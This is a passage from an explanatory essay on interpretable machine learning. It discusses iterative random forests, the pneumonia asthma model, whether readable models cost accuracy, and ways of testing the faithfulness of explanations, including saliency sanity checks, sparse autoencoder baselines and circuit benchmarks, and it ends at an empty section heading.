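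In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) studied 7,809 DNA segments, about 10% of which were active enhancers in the early embryo. They had data on how strongly 23 transcription factors had bound to each segment and on 13 chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA. They trained a model to predict which segments were active, then searched the model for combinations of these features.

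The method starts with an ordinary random forest of 500 decision trees. At each branching point, a tree considers a few randomly chosen features and splits on the best one. The program then scores every feature by how well its splits separated active segments from inactive ones, and grows a second forest in which high-scoring features are considered more often. It repeats this until it has five forests. The reweighting keeps important features near the top of the trees, so weaker features that matter only in combination with them are more likely to appear below.

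Next, the program follows segments down the trees of the last forest and notes which features each path uses. It picks five paths that end in "active" and keeps only the features that all five share. A combination found on 80% of paths has about a one in three chance of appearing on all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while one found on 20% of paths has about one chance in 3,000. Repeating this many times reveals the common combinations without the need to list every possible one.

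Finally, the program repeats the last forest and the search on 30 random resamples of the data. The stability score of a combination S is

sta(S) = (number of resamples in which S appears) / 30.

Basu and colleagues called a combination stable if its score was above 0.5.

The final forest predicted about as well as an ordinary one. Both had an area of 0.5 under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score about 0.1 here. The final forest was right about 71% of the test segments it labelled active. But the first forest contained no stable triples, and the fifth contained nine. If those triples are real, this satisfies the rule for progress, since researchers learned more from the model without losing predictive accuracy.

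Descriptive accuracy is less certain than it was for the stroke list. The combinations come directly from the forest's paths, but two features can share a path because each matters separately. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish features that work together from features whose effects merely add up. They examined some triples further, and one looks like a rule requiring all three of the proteins Krüppel, Zelda and Giant. Fewer than 10% of test segments with little Krüppel were active, whatever the levels of Zelda and Giant. Among segments with more Krüppel, the share rose as high as 60% when Zelda and Giant were also plentiful.

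They also tested the method on artificial data with a known rule. Four of 50 features determined the outcome, and they flipped 20% of the labels to add noise. An ordinary forest never yielded the full four-way combination. With enough training data, the fourth and fifth forests always ranked it as the most stable four-way combination.

Murdoch and colleagues classify iterative random forests as a post hoc method, which should leave predictive accuracy unchanged. The search through the paths does leave it unchanged, but the reweighting grows a new forest each time, which can change the predictions. In a second case study, on how human cells splice RNA, reweighting raised the precision-recall score by 0.07, to 0.51. Basu and colleagues warn that it could also reduce accuracy when the outcome depends on many features. The method is therefore partly model-based, and evaluating it requires checking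 all three criteria.

The evidence for relevance is that decades of earlier studies had already reported 16 of the 20 stable pairs of transcription factors that the method found. Basu and colleagues accepted a pair if one member was known to regulate the other, or if researchers had linked the binding of both to higher activity in other genes. Murdoch and colleagues summarise this as identifying interactions "with 80% accuracy", which is loose because the other four pairs may be mistakes or discoveries, and the figure doesn't include known pairs that the method missed. The 80% would also be less impressive if many of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 factors would have met the same criteria.

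The relevance is also hard to call indisputable because biologists already knew about the pairs that earlier studies had confirmed. The triples were new, but researchers had studied such combinations in only a handful of enhancers, so Basu and colleagues had almost nothing to compare them with and offered them as candidates for experiments. They also cautioned that a stable combination does not necessarily mean that the proteins physically interact. The study gave biologists a good reason to try the method's suggestions, but it did not solve their problem.

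Later work has strengthened the case. *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) describes a version of the method that also records the direction of each effect. This version recovered every link, with the correct sign, in the known network of gap genes, which help to lay out the embryo's body. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Boolean interaction recovery from tree ensemble obtained via random forests*, supplied theoretical support for the case where the outcome follows Boolean (AND-type) rules. The best evidence comes from *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, which applied the signed version to 1,405 genetic variants to explain differences in human heart muscle mass. The study searched a forest for combinations only if the forest predicted reasonably well. Laboratory experiments then confirmed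 four of the five genes and gene combinations it suggested, according to Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. Five is a small sample, but the experiments could have shown the suggestions to be wrong.

### Borrowed terms and undefined ones

Much of the framework's vocabulary predates it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) credits Lipton with "post hoc interpretability", and simulatability was also his term. Murdoch and colleagues changed simulatability by requiring that the person who can work through the model be someone "for whom the interpretation is intended". A model that a statistician can simulate may therefore not count as simulatable if the interpretation is intended for a patient.

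Lipton treated simulatability as one of several things people might mean by interpretability, but Murdoch and colleagues treat it as a way to achieve descriptive accuracy, along with sparsity and modularity. A model is modular if people can understand parts of it separately, as in Murdoch and colleagues' example of the pneumonia model with the asthma rule. On this view, a short rule list is good because its shortness helps someone get a true and useful answer.

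The framework excludes one of the motives for interpretability that Lipton lists, finding causes. Murdoch and colleagues hold that interpretable machine learning can describe relationships and suggest causes to test, but can't verify those causes. They illustrate this with a lawsuit over admissions to Harvard. An early analysis by Harvard's own research office found a coefficient of −0.418 for being Asian American and not from a low-income family, which corresponds to odds of admission about a third lower. Harvard's expert later included other variables, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider both sides' analyses flawed because such models can at best establish an association.

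The most important undefined word is "insight", because the definition of relevance depends on it. Later definitions have tended to repeat the word. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes explainability as providing insights to a targeted audience to fulfil a need, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) refers to "human-understandable insights". Both definitions take the audience into account, but neither specifies anything an experimenter could measure.

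Insight could mean a feeling of understanding. A false explanation could then be relevant if it satisfied its audience, and Miller's evidence suggests that simple, familiar stories often would. Insight could instead mean being able to do something new, such as predict the model's next decision or choose which gene to study. Researchers can test that, though the right test would depend on the audience. Sanchez and Yu, one of whom helped create the framework, have moved towards this second meaning by defining relevance as usefulness to specific stakeholders for a specific task.

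The 2019 paper doesn't settle whether a false interpretation can be relevant. Its opening definition applies "relevant" to knowledge, which Singh and colleagues read as implying that the information is correct, so relevance would depend on predictive and descriptive accuracy. But its formal definition applies the word to any interpretation that provides insight, so a false interpretation could still be relevant.

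The definition also leaves open who chooses the problem, though in the cycle the practitioner does. A lender might choose the problem of reducing defaults, and an attribution that gives ten points to late payments could help with that. Dana wants to get a loan, and she can't tell from the same ten points whether clearing one late payment would be enough.

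## Does an interpretation need an accurate model?

Suppose the lender's network predicted which borrowers would default barely better than guessing. An analyst who concluded from it that late payments raise the risk of default would have little reason to believe this, since the network has evidently missed most of what separates good borrowers from bad ones. Murdoch and colleagues argue more generally that if a model approximates the relationships in the data poorly, whatever people extract from it is unlikely to be accurate, however carefully they do so.

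An auditor would disagree. If the lender is using this network on real applicants, she wants to know what it does, especially its mistakes, such as the false pattern about incomes just under £31,000.

Whether an interpretation needs an accurate model depends on what the claim is about. The analyst uses the network as evidence for a claim about borrowers, so a bad fit weakens her claim. The auditor's claim is about the network itself, so it could be true even if the network's predictions were no better than chance.

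A model's accuracy also has to be judged against the best accuracy possible for the problem. Some borrowers default because they lose their jobs after taking out the loan, and nothing in the lender's records could predict that. If the best possible model would classify 75% of borrowers correctly, one that classifies 74% correctly has learned nearly everything in the records that helps predict default.

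### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, their AUC, the ranking measure used for the stroke list, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, which is the source of Lipton's example. The pattern arose because patients with asthma were treated aggressively, which usually meant going straight to intensive care, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

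The neural networks had surely learned the pattern too, and the project went ahead with logistic regression instead. The researchers knew how to remove the asthma problem from a network, for example by retraining it without that feature, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

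Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible readable model. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and described each with 46 features, from age and blood pressure to chest X-ray findings. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g converts this probability p into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where contributions can be added. β₀ is the starting score, about −2.2 for a risk of roughly 10%. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points for one feature. The curve can take almost any shape, whereas logistic regression requires a straight line. The curve for age gives about −0.25 to patients under 50 and about +0.35 to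 85-year-olds.

Each fᵢⱼ is an adjustment for two features together and can be viewed as a heat map. Cancer, for instance, adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. The program kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, bringing the model to 56 terms, and a doctor can look at each term separately. Each extra point on the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

The curve for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. A doctor who sees this can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had also learned such patterns about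 chest pain and heart disease, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning program happened not to produce rules about them.

### Why the test records could not show the danger

The model could pass a test on similar hospital records because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Such records let a model estimate

P(death | features, usual care),

but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know

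P(death | features, treatment at home).

The two may be close for many patients, but they are far apart for those with asthma, because their usual care was intensive care. Deleting the asthma term makes the model safer for triage but probably lowers its test score a little, since the term fits the records.

The asthma rule therefore passes both tests discussed so far, since it is true of the model and of the records. But it fails as a guide to treatment, so good predictive accuracy is not enough when someone plans to act on a prediction in a way that changes the outcome.

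Reading the model exposed the problem only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Existing knowledge was less help with the age curve, which jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether the first jump reflects retirement and the second reflects a difference in how practitioners treat patients over 85, but they can't rule out that the second is an artefact of the model. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

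### What an average score leaves out

Some features can also inflate a test score. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using answers from 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. All ten models matched the AUC of about 0.89 reported in earlier studies of this survey. The researchers then removed two features that tend to follow heart trouble, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, and every model's AUC fell by about 0.05. An interpretation that named angina as the main warning sign would have accurately described the original models, but it would have been nearly useless for screening, because people with that diagnosis are already under a doctor's care.

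Average accuracy can hide unequal errors between groups. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a single risk threshold meant to catch at least 85% of cases. Their readable model caught 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women, and a black-box model had almost the same gap. This doesn't prove that either model learned women's risk factors badly, because heart attacks are less common among women, so fewer women score above a shared threshold even if the model describes them well. An analyst who wants to make claims about women has to check separately how well the model fits them.

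Because the model was readable, Bin Tareaf and colleagues could edit the terms involving sex and adjust the baseline for each group. These changes cut the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. But they also widened the gap between men and women in the share of flagged people who had actually had a heart attack, from 3.8 points to 7.0.

The test population may also differ from the population of interest. The survey, by design, includes more of some groups than a random sample would. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the population, all ten AUCs rose by 0.020 to 0.022, several times the difference between the best and worst models. They also applied the 2022 models, unchanged, to 430,755 respondents from 2023, and no model's AUC fell by more than 0.002. This is good evidence that the models perform about as well a year later, though only within one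 survey in one country.

Billa and colleagues compared readable methods under a more severe shift between training and test data. For problems with a numerical outcome, they held back one quarter of the range of outcomes from training and tested the models on that quarter. Decision trees and polynomial formulas dropped in the rankings, while the best additive models stayed near the top.

Retraining is a further check, and it matters more for interpretation than for prediction. Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to 100 resamples of the patients and drew error bars on the curves, which made them wary of the jump at 86. They warn that adding or removing features could also change the remaining features' curves. Bin Tareaf and colleagues retrained their readable model on the 2023 survey, and the new risk curves fell within the uncertainty bands of the old ones. This is a harder test than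 resampling because it uses respondents from a different year.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that readable models usually fitted worse. If they always did, anyone using one to learn about the world would have weaker evidence for their conclusions. In 2001 Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and he graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction.

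Cynthia Rudin rejects this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. Her argument starts from another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, which is that a dataset often allows many different models with about the same error. The Rashomon set contains all of these models:

R(ε) = { f in F : Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε }

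F is the collection of models under consideration, f* is the best of them, and ε is the extra error someone is willing to accept.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, one of two borrowers with identical files may default because of an illness. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, which leads analysts to choose simpler ones, and it leaves a larger share of models with about the same score. A large set is also likely to contain a simple model, because a complicated function often has a smoother one close to it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a simpler model of about equal accuracy exists under certain assumptions, most importantly that simple models can closely approximate complicated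 ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends the argument to show that larger Rashomon sets contain more of these simpler models.

Rudin cites early evidence from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and replied to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley's models performed equally well with 27 to 36 features, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin had a similar experience predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors led to a much larger improvement.

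Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. She treats image recognition as a different kind of task because its labels involve little noise (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair), and she accepts that very complex networks dominate there. The proof also shows only that a simpler model exists. That model may be hard to find, and it may still be unreadable. A polynomial of lower degree, for example, is mathematically simpler but not necessarily easy to read. As a rough check, Rudin, Chen and colleagues recommend training several very different kinds of model. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large.

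Murdoch and colleagues write in one passage that readable models fall short of reasonable accuracy "in many instances", which is a stronger claim than their "sometimes" elsewhere. Rudin wrote in the 2018 paper that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black-box model. Both claims can be true, because her examples come mostly from tabular data with meaningful features, while theirs include images.

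### The benchmarks

Comparisons on real data support Rudin in some cases and Breiman in others. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older study by David Hand, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Newer results distinguish linear models from more flexible readable ones. The first three rows below come from Caruana and colleagues and from Bin Tareaf and colleagues (after they removed the two features). The last two rows cover datasets from *XNNTab* (2025), which introduced a neural network that its designers class as fully interpretable. Their scores are macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and counts every class equally.

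| Data | Measure | Linear model | Flexible readable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from pneumonia | AUC | 0.843 | 0.858 | about 0.86 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| Past heart attack | AUC | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |
| XNNTab, dataset "CH" | Macro F1 | 0.601 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| XNNTab, dataset "CO" | Macro F1 | 0.476 | 0.878 | 0.942 |

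On the heart data, the choice of model makes little difference, as Rudin would expect of a noisy problem. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat a loss of less than 0.005 as negligible, and their readable model lost less than that against each of the nine others. It was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, compared with 1,154 seconds for the most accurate model, a pretrained neural network. On "CO", by contrast, a linear model would perform very badly, and even the best readable model loses 0.064.

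How much accuracy readable models seem to lose depends on which models count as readable. Breiman seems to have meant linear models and the decision trees of his day, and for those the table supports him. Rudin also counts additive models and trees that modern computers have optimised. But the additive model for hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can read the few that matter most for one patient, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind.

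In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) show that a model can avoid losing accuracy if it only has to meet a weaker standard of interpretability. They changed the last layer of a pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases. The changed network performed on par with ordinary versions across 55 datasets. People can see which cases counted and how much, but the earlier layers that determine which cases are similar are still opaque.

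Leaderboards make the loss of accuracy from using a readable model look larger. In *TabArena* (2025), neural networks and gradient-boosted trees took the top places. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the ranking, with 99 methods on 51 datasets. The paper's own pretrained network came 11th with 1,676 Elo points, while linear models scored 988 even after tuning. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 98% of the time. But Elo counts wins and ignores their margins. A black box that beat a readable model by 0.001 on every dataset would have a huge lead in points, even though so small a difference might not matter to a lender.

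Billa and colleagues found a trade-off between simplicity and predictive accuracy among readable methods, but they left out black-box models, so their results can't settle the dispute. Adding polynomial terms to a linear formula could improve its predictions but made the formula much longer. Decision trees optimised to be small predicted slightly less well than ordinary ones and took about 100 times as long to train.

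For tables of meaningful features with noisy outcomes, then, a flexible readable model will often lose little or no accuracy. No general result establishes whether the lender's own data are of this kind, but the lender can find out by training both sorts of model and comparing them on the same test loans.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The Rashomon effect can help someone find a readable model, but it also makes it harder to learn about nature from that model. Breiman pointed out that two statisticians may each fit a model that passes every standard check, yet the two models "give different pictures of nature's mechanism".

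Suppose that heavy repayments and late payments usually occur together among the lender's borrowers. One rule list might use only repayments and another only late payments, and each might predict 88% of the test loans correctly. Dana fails both lists, but for different reasons. Each reason accurately describes its own list, and the test loans give no grounds for preferring either as an explanation of why people default. The reason Dana hears depends on which list the lender chose, and that choice may have been arbitrary.

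Models with the same score can also disagree about individuals. In the heart study, the readable model's predictions had correlations of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based black boxes, but 0.83 with those of the pretrained networks. Some of this gap may be a difference of scale, since training gave extra weight to the rarer class for every model except the pretrained networks.

An auditor can ignore the rest of the Rashomon set because only one of its models is used to make decisions, but an analyst studying borrowers has to consider the others too. For the analyst, Rudin recommends the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which finds many good models on many resamples of the data and records how important each feature is across all of them. If late payments mattered in almost every good model, the analyst would have much better evidence than a single rule list could provide.

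Even then, she would have found a reliable predictor, which may not be a cause. Rudin gives the example of past crimes, which help to predict future ones without causing them. The asthma pattern would probably pass this check too, because including it would help any model fit those hospital records.

### What accuracy means for a language model

The pneumonia model predicts one outcome for one kind of patient, so researchers can measure its accuracy on a defined population. A general-purpose language model has no such single outcome. It is first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and perplexity measures how well it predicts unseen text. Low perplexity is evidence that the model has learned how people write, but a model can lower its perplexity by predicting false claims that are common in the text, such as a myth about credit scores repeated on thousands of web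 pages.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, but those ratings are not outcomes in the world either. Predictive accuracy in Murdoch and colleagues' sense applies again only once someone specifies a task and a population. If the lender uses a language model to recommend which loans to refuse, it can compare the recommendations with what borrowers later did. The earlier warnings still apply, including the one about features that give the answer away, because the training text may have included a test question.

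A researcher who wants to learn about the world from a language model therefore needs to test it on the relationship she is studying. High scores on medical exams would be weak evidence that its internal features reveal which genes work together. Claims about the model itself don't require it to be accurate. The neuron that adds the name "John" does so whether the sentence is true or false, and an engineer studying why a model repeats a myth needs to examine the cases it gets wrong.

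Language also shows that noise alone doesn't guarantee that a simple model will predict well. Rudin groups language with images as problems without noise, which fits tasks that have one right answer. But next-word prediction is noisy by her definition, because the same opening words can continue in many ways, and Barbiero and colleagues' concept-only model still predicted even simple stories far worse than an ordinary model did. Rudin's argument also requires that simple models can come close to complicated ones, and that condition seems to fail here.

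## Can the match between an explanation and a model be measured?

The lender can check its network's predictions because it knows which of the 2,000 test borrowers defaulted, but it has no such record of how the network arrived at its estimates. If one attribution method gives Dana's late payments 10 points and another gives them 6, the lender can't learn from its loan archive or its loan officers which number is closer to what the network did.

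Researchers therefore predict what should happen if an explanation is accurate, and then check whether it does. Of the 617 papers surveyed in *Position*, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, the more common name for descriptive accuracy. But when the same team asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or just assumed it.

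### Randomising the weights

Much of the present worry goes back to an experiment on saliency maps, which shade each pixel of an image by its importance to the prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change any map that explains what the network has learned.

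They tried this on Inception v3, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. They made a map for a photograph, such as one of a junco (a small bird), and then randomised the network one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input, until nothing it had learned was left. After each step they made the map again and compared it with the original.

The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed as the weights were randomized. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together.

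The failed maps had seemed convincing because they looked like the bird. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces the outlines in any picture without using a model, and its output closely resembled the failed maps.

Two other methods, including the popular integrated gradients, passed or failed depending on how similarity was measured. A person could still see the bird in their maps after several blocks were randomized, and a correlation that ignored plus and minus signs also showed that the maps were similar. A correlation that included the signs, and so distinguished evidence for "junco" from evidence against it, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

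In a second test, the team shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction, much as it did for a network trained on the true labels.

Later work made some of these verdicts less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results depend on the technique used to randomise the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that they also depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

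The randomisation test can disqualify a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method is accurate. Suppose a method worked out the correct attribution for Dana and every other applicant, then swapped the scores for income and late payments. Its output would still change whenever the weights did, so it would pass the test, yet it would be wrong about almost every applicant.

### Deleting features

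A deletion test checks an explanation's ranking of the features. The researcher removes the top-ranked feature, then the next, and records how fast the model's output changes. A faster change suggests a better ranking, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with LendingClub applicants.

The network needs three numbers, so a researcher who removes one from Dana's file has to replace it, and the result depends on the replacement she chooses. Zero late payments would make Dana look like a careful borrower, while an average of, say, 0.7 is a value that no borrower has. Some replacements also produce files unlike any in the training data. The estimate may then change because the file is unusual, whether or not the network relied on late payments. Photographs have the same problem, since covering the bird with a grey square adds a strange object to the image.

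Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019. They deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how much accuracy dropped. Because the new network was trained on images with blank patches, the patches' unfamiliarity could no longer explain the drop. Many popular methods were no better than random selection at choosing pixels.

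But retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. If heavy repayments and late payments usually occur together, a network trained without late payments will learn to use repayments instead and may lose almost no accuracy. The test would then give late payments a low score, even if the original network relied on them for every refusal. The score measures how much a feature improves predictions when the other features are available, which is more useful to a biologist studying genes than to an applicant asking about one bank's network.

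### Planting the answer

Researchers can also generate artificial data from a known rule and check explanations against that rule, as Basu and colleagues did with their forests. But a network trained on the data may learn something other than the rule. If the rule is to refuse anyone with three late payments, the network might use heavy repayments as a substitute. An accurate explanation would then cite repayments, and the test would count it as wrong.

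A safer test is to build the correct answer into the model. This has become an important check on sparse autoencoders, which turn a network's internal activity into a list of features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four designs of autoencoder on it, each with room for exactly 3,200 features.

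In the more realistic version of the experiment, some features were much more common than others. All four designs produced reconstructions that accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth found 43%. The reconstruction score alone therefore couldn't distinguish the fourth design from the others.

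The planted features were simpler than real ones in that each was active independently of the rest. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. That's plausible, though a method's success on artificial activity would be weaker evidence of how it performs on a language model than its failure is.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran the usual analysis but deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once, so it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from machine learning, where attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. In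 its own small demonstration, a classifier used the activity of a language model with random weights to predict the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and did better than chance.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied a version of the 2018 test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to pick out the words on which the feature was active. Scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random versions of the largest model tested, though the gap was wider for small models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control experiment that fed the network noise instead of words.

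These descriptions may be accurate. A random network still passes on differences between the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only for "Tuesday". The description "Tuesday" fits that feature perfectly, but the feature reflects nothing learned in training. Heap and colleagues found that the range of words per feature better distinguished trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one word or a few.

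Korznikov and colleagues also used real language models, but randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Their baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on three common measures. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a few features. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

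The editing result comes from the mildest baseline, which was only partly random. The direction representing each feature could move during training, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. That leaves a lot of room to learn, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with one perpendicular to the start. When the team fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the share of variation reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The experiment is therefore good evidence that high scores don't prove an autoencoder has found real features, but weaker evidence that trained autoencoders find none. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the scores.

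In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests. One test trains a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data where every doctor is male. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder for artificial activity by giving it the true features, and compared it with 35 trained ones. At the usual setting, the test ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones. When the test switched off 500 features, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between score and true quality.

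That measure and a related one could also get worse as training went on. A method that detects concepts from a few features did much better, and its correlation with true quality reached 0.87. Chanin's most reliable measure was a version of that method that used 113 datasets instead of five. The field therefore has at least one fairly good test, though even that one was weak at separating variants of a single design.

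### Intervening on circuits

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a network carry out a task, so researchers test it by disabling the other parts. For example, a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on this sentence but replaces the signals outside the circuit with signals recorded from another sentence, such as one with different names. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit was enough to perform the task.

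Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer that fits the other sentence. N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every signal replaced. If m is 4 for N, 3 for the circuit and 0 for ∅, then f is 0.75.

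Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so the benchmark has two scores, both averaged over circuits of many sizes. The first rewards a high f. The second measures the distance between f and 1, so zero is best. Suppose a circuit leaves out a part that usually makes the model more likely to answer "John", and reaches an f of 1.3. Its first score improves because it does the task better than the whole model, but its second gets worse because it behaves differently from the whole model. The second score is more relevant to descriptive accuracy, since an explanation should include the parts that cause the model's mistakes.

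Circuits chosen at random had distances between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best method for each task and model got between 0.00 and 0.18, so these methods clearly do better than chance. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for the concept of animacy (whether something is alive) also beat random sets of connections of the same size, by 85.6% to 93.5% in faithfulness across four models. But in *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on the paper's measure for two sets of exam-style questions, so a small positive score may be no better than chance.

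Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked the true connections above the rest. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and random ranking scored 0.44. The most direct method, which replaces each connection in turn and measures the exact effect, scored only 0.28, yet it had the smallest distance on the Mary and John task in GPT-2. They suggest that it scored poorly on the small model because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples, and because it tests one connection at a time when several may matter together.

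The benchmark's other half tests claims about what a part of the network represents. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, it should carry a 1 and answer 42. The researcher replaces the activity thought to represent the carry with the activity from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and predicts that the answer will become 32. In Llama 3.1, the best method's predictions were right 54% of the time on average across layers and 65% in the best layer, which is fairly weak support for the hypothesis.

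Sparse autoencoders did no better here than the raw numbers in the network's activity. On simple science questions, for example, predictions about which answer Gemma 2 would give were right 70% of the time using autoencoder features and 82% using the raw numbers. The best method on average scored 88%. It searches for directions in the activity that make the hypothesis work as well as possible, which raises the question of how much searching should be allowed.

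Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how its activity is translated into the algorithm's terms. In their experiments, a flexible enough translation produced a 100% match between language models with random weights and an algorithm for the Mary and John task, even though the models could not do the task. The usual methods avoid this by permitting only linear translations, but models may not store all their information linearly.

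This makes later progress on the benchmark hard to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods on this half of the benchmark. These methods may have found information that linear methods missed, or they may have scored higher because their translations are more flexible. Running them on a random network would help show which. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, a simpler translation was enough for a perfect score. The simplicity of the translation might therefore be better evidence of what a model has learned than the score is.

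### When the scores conflict

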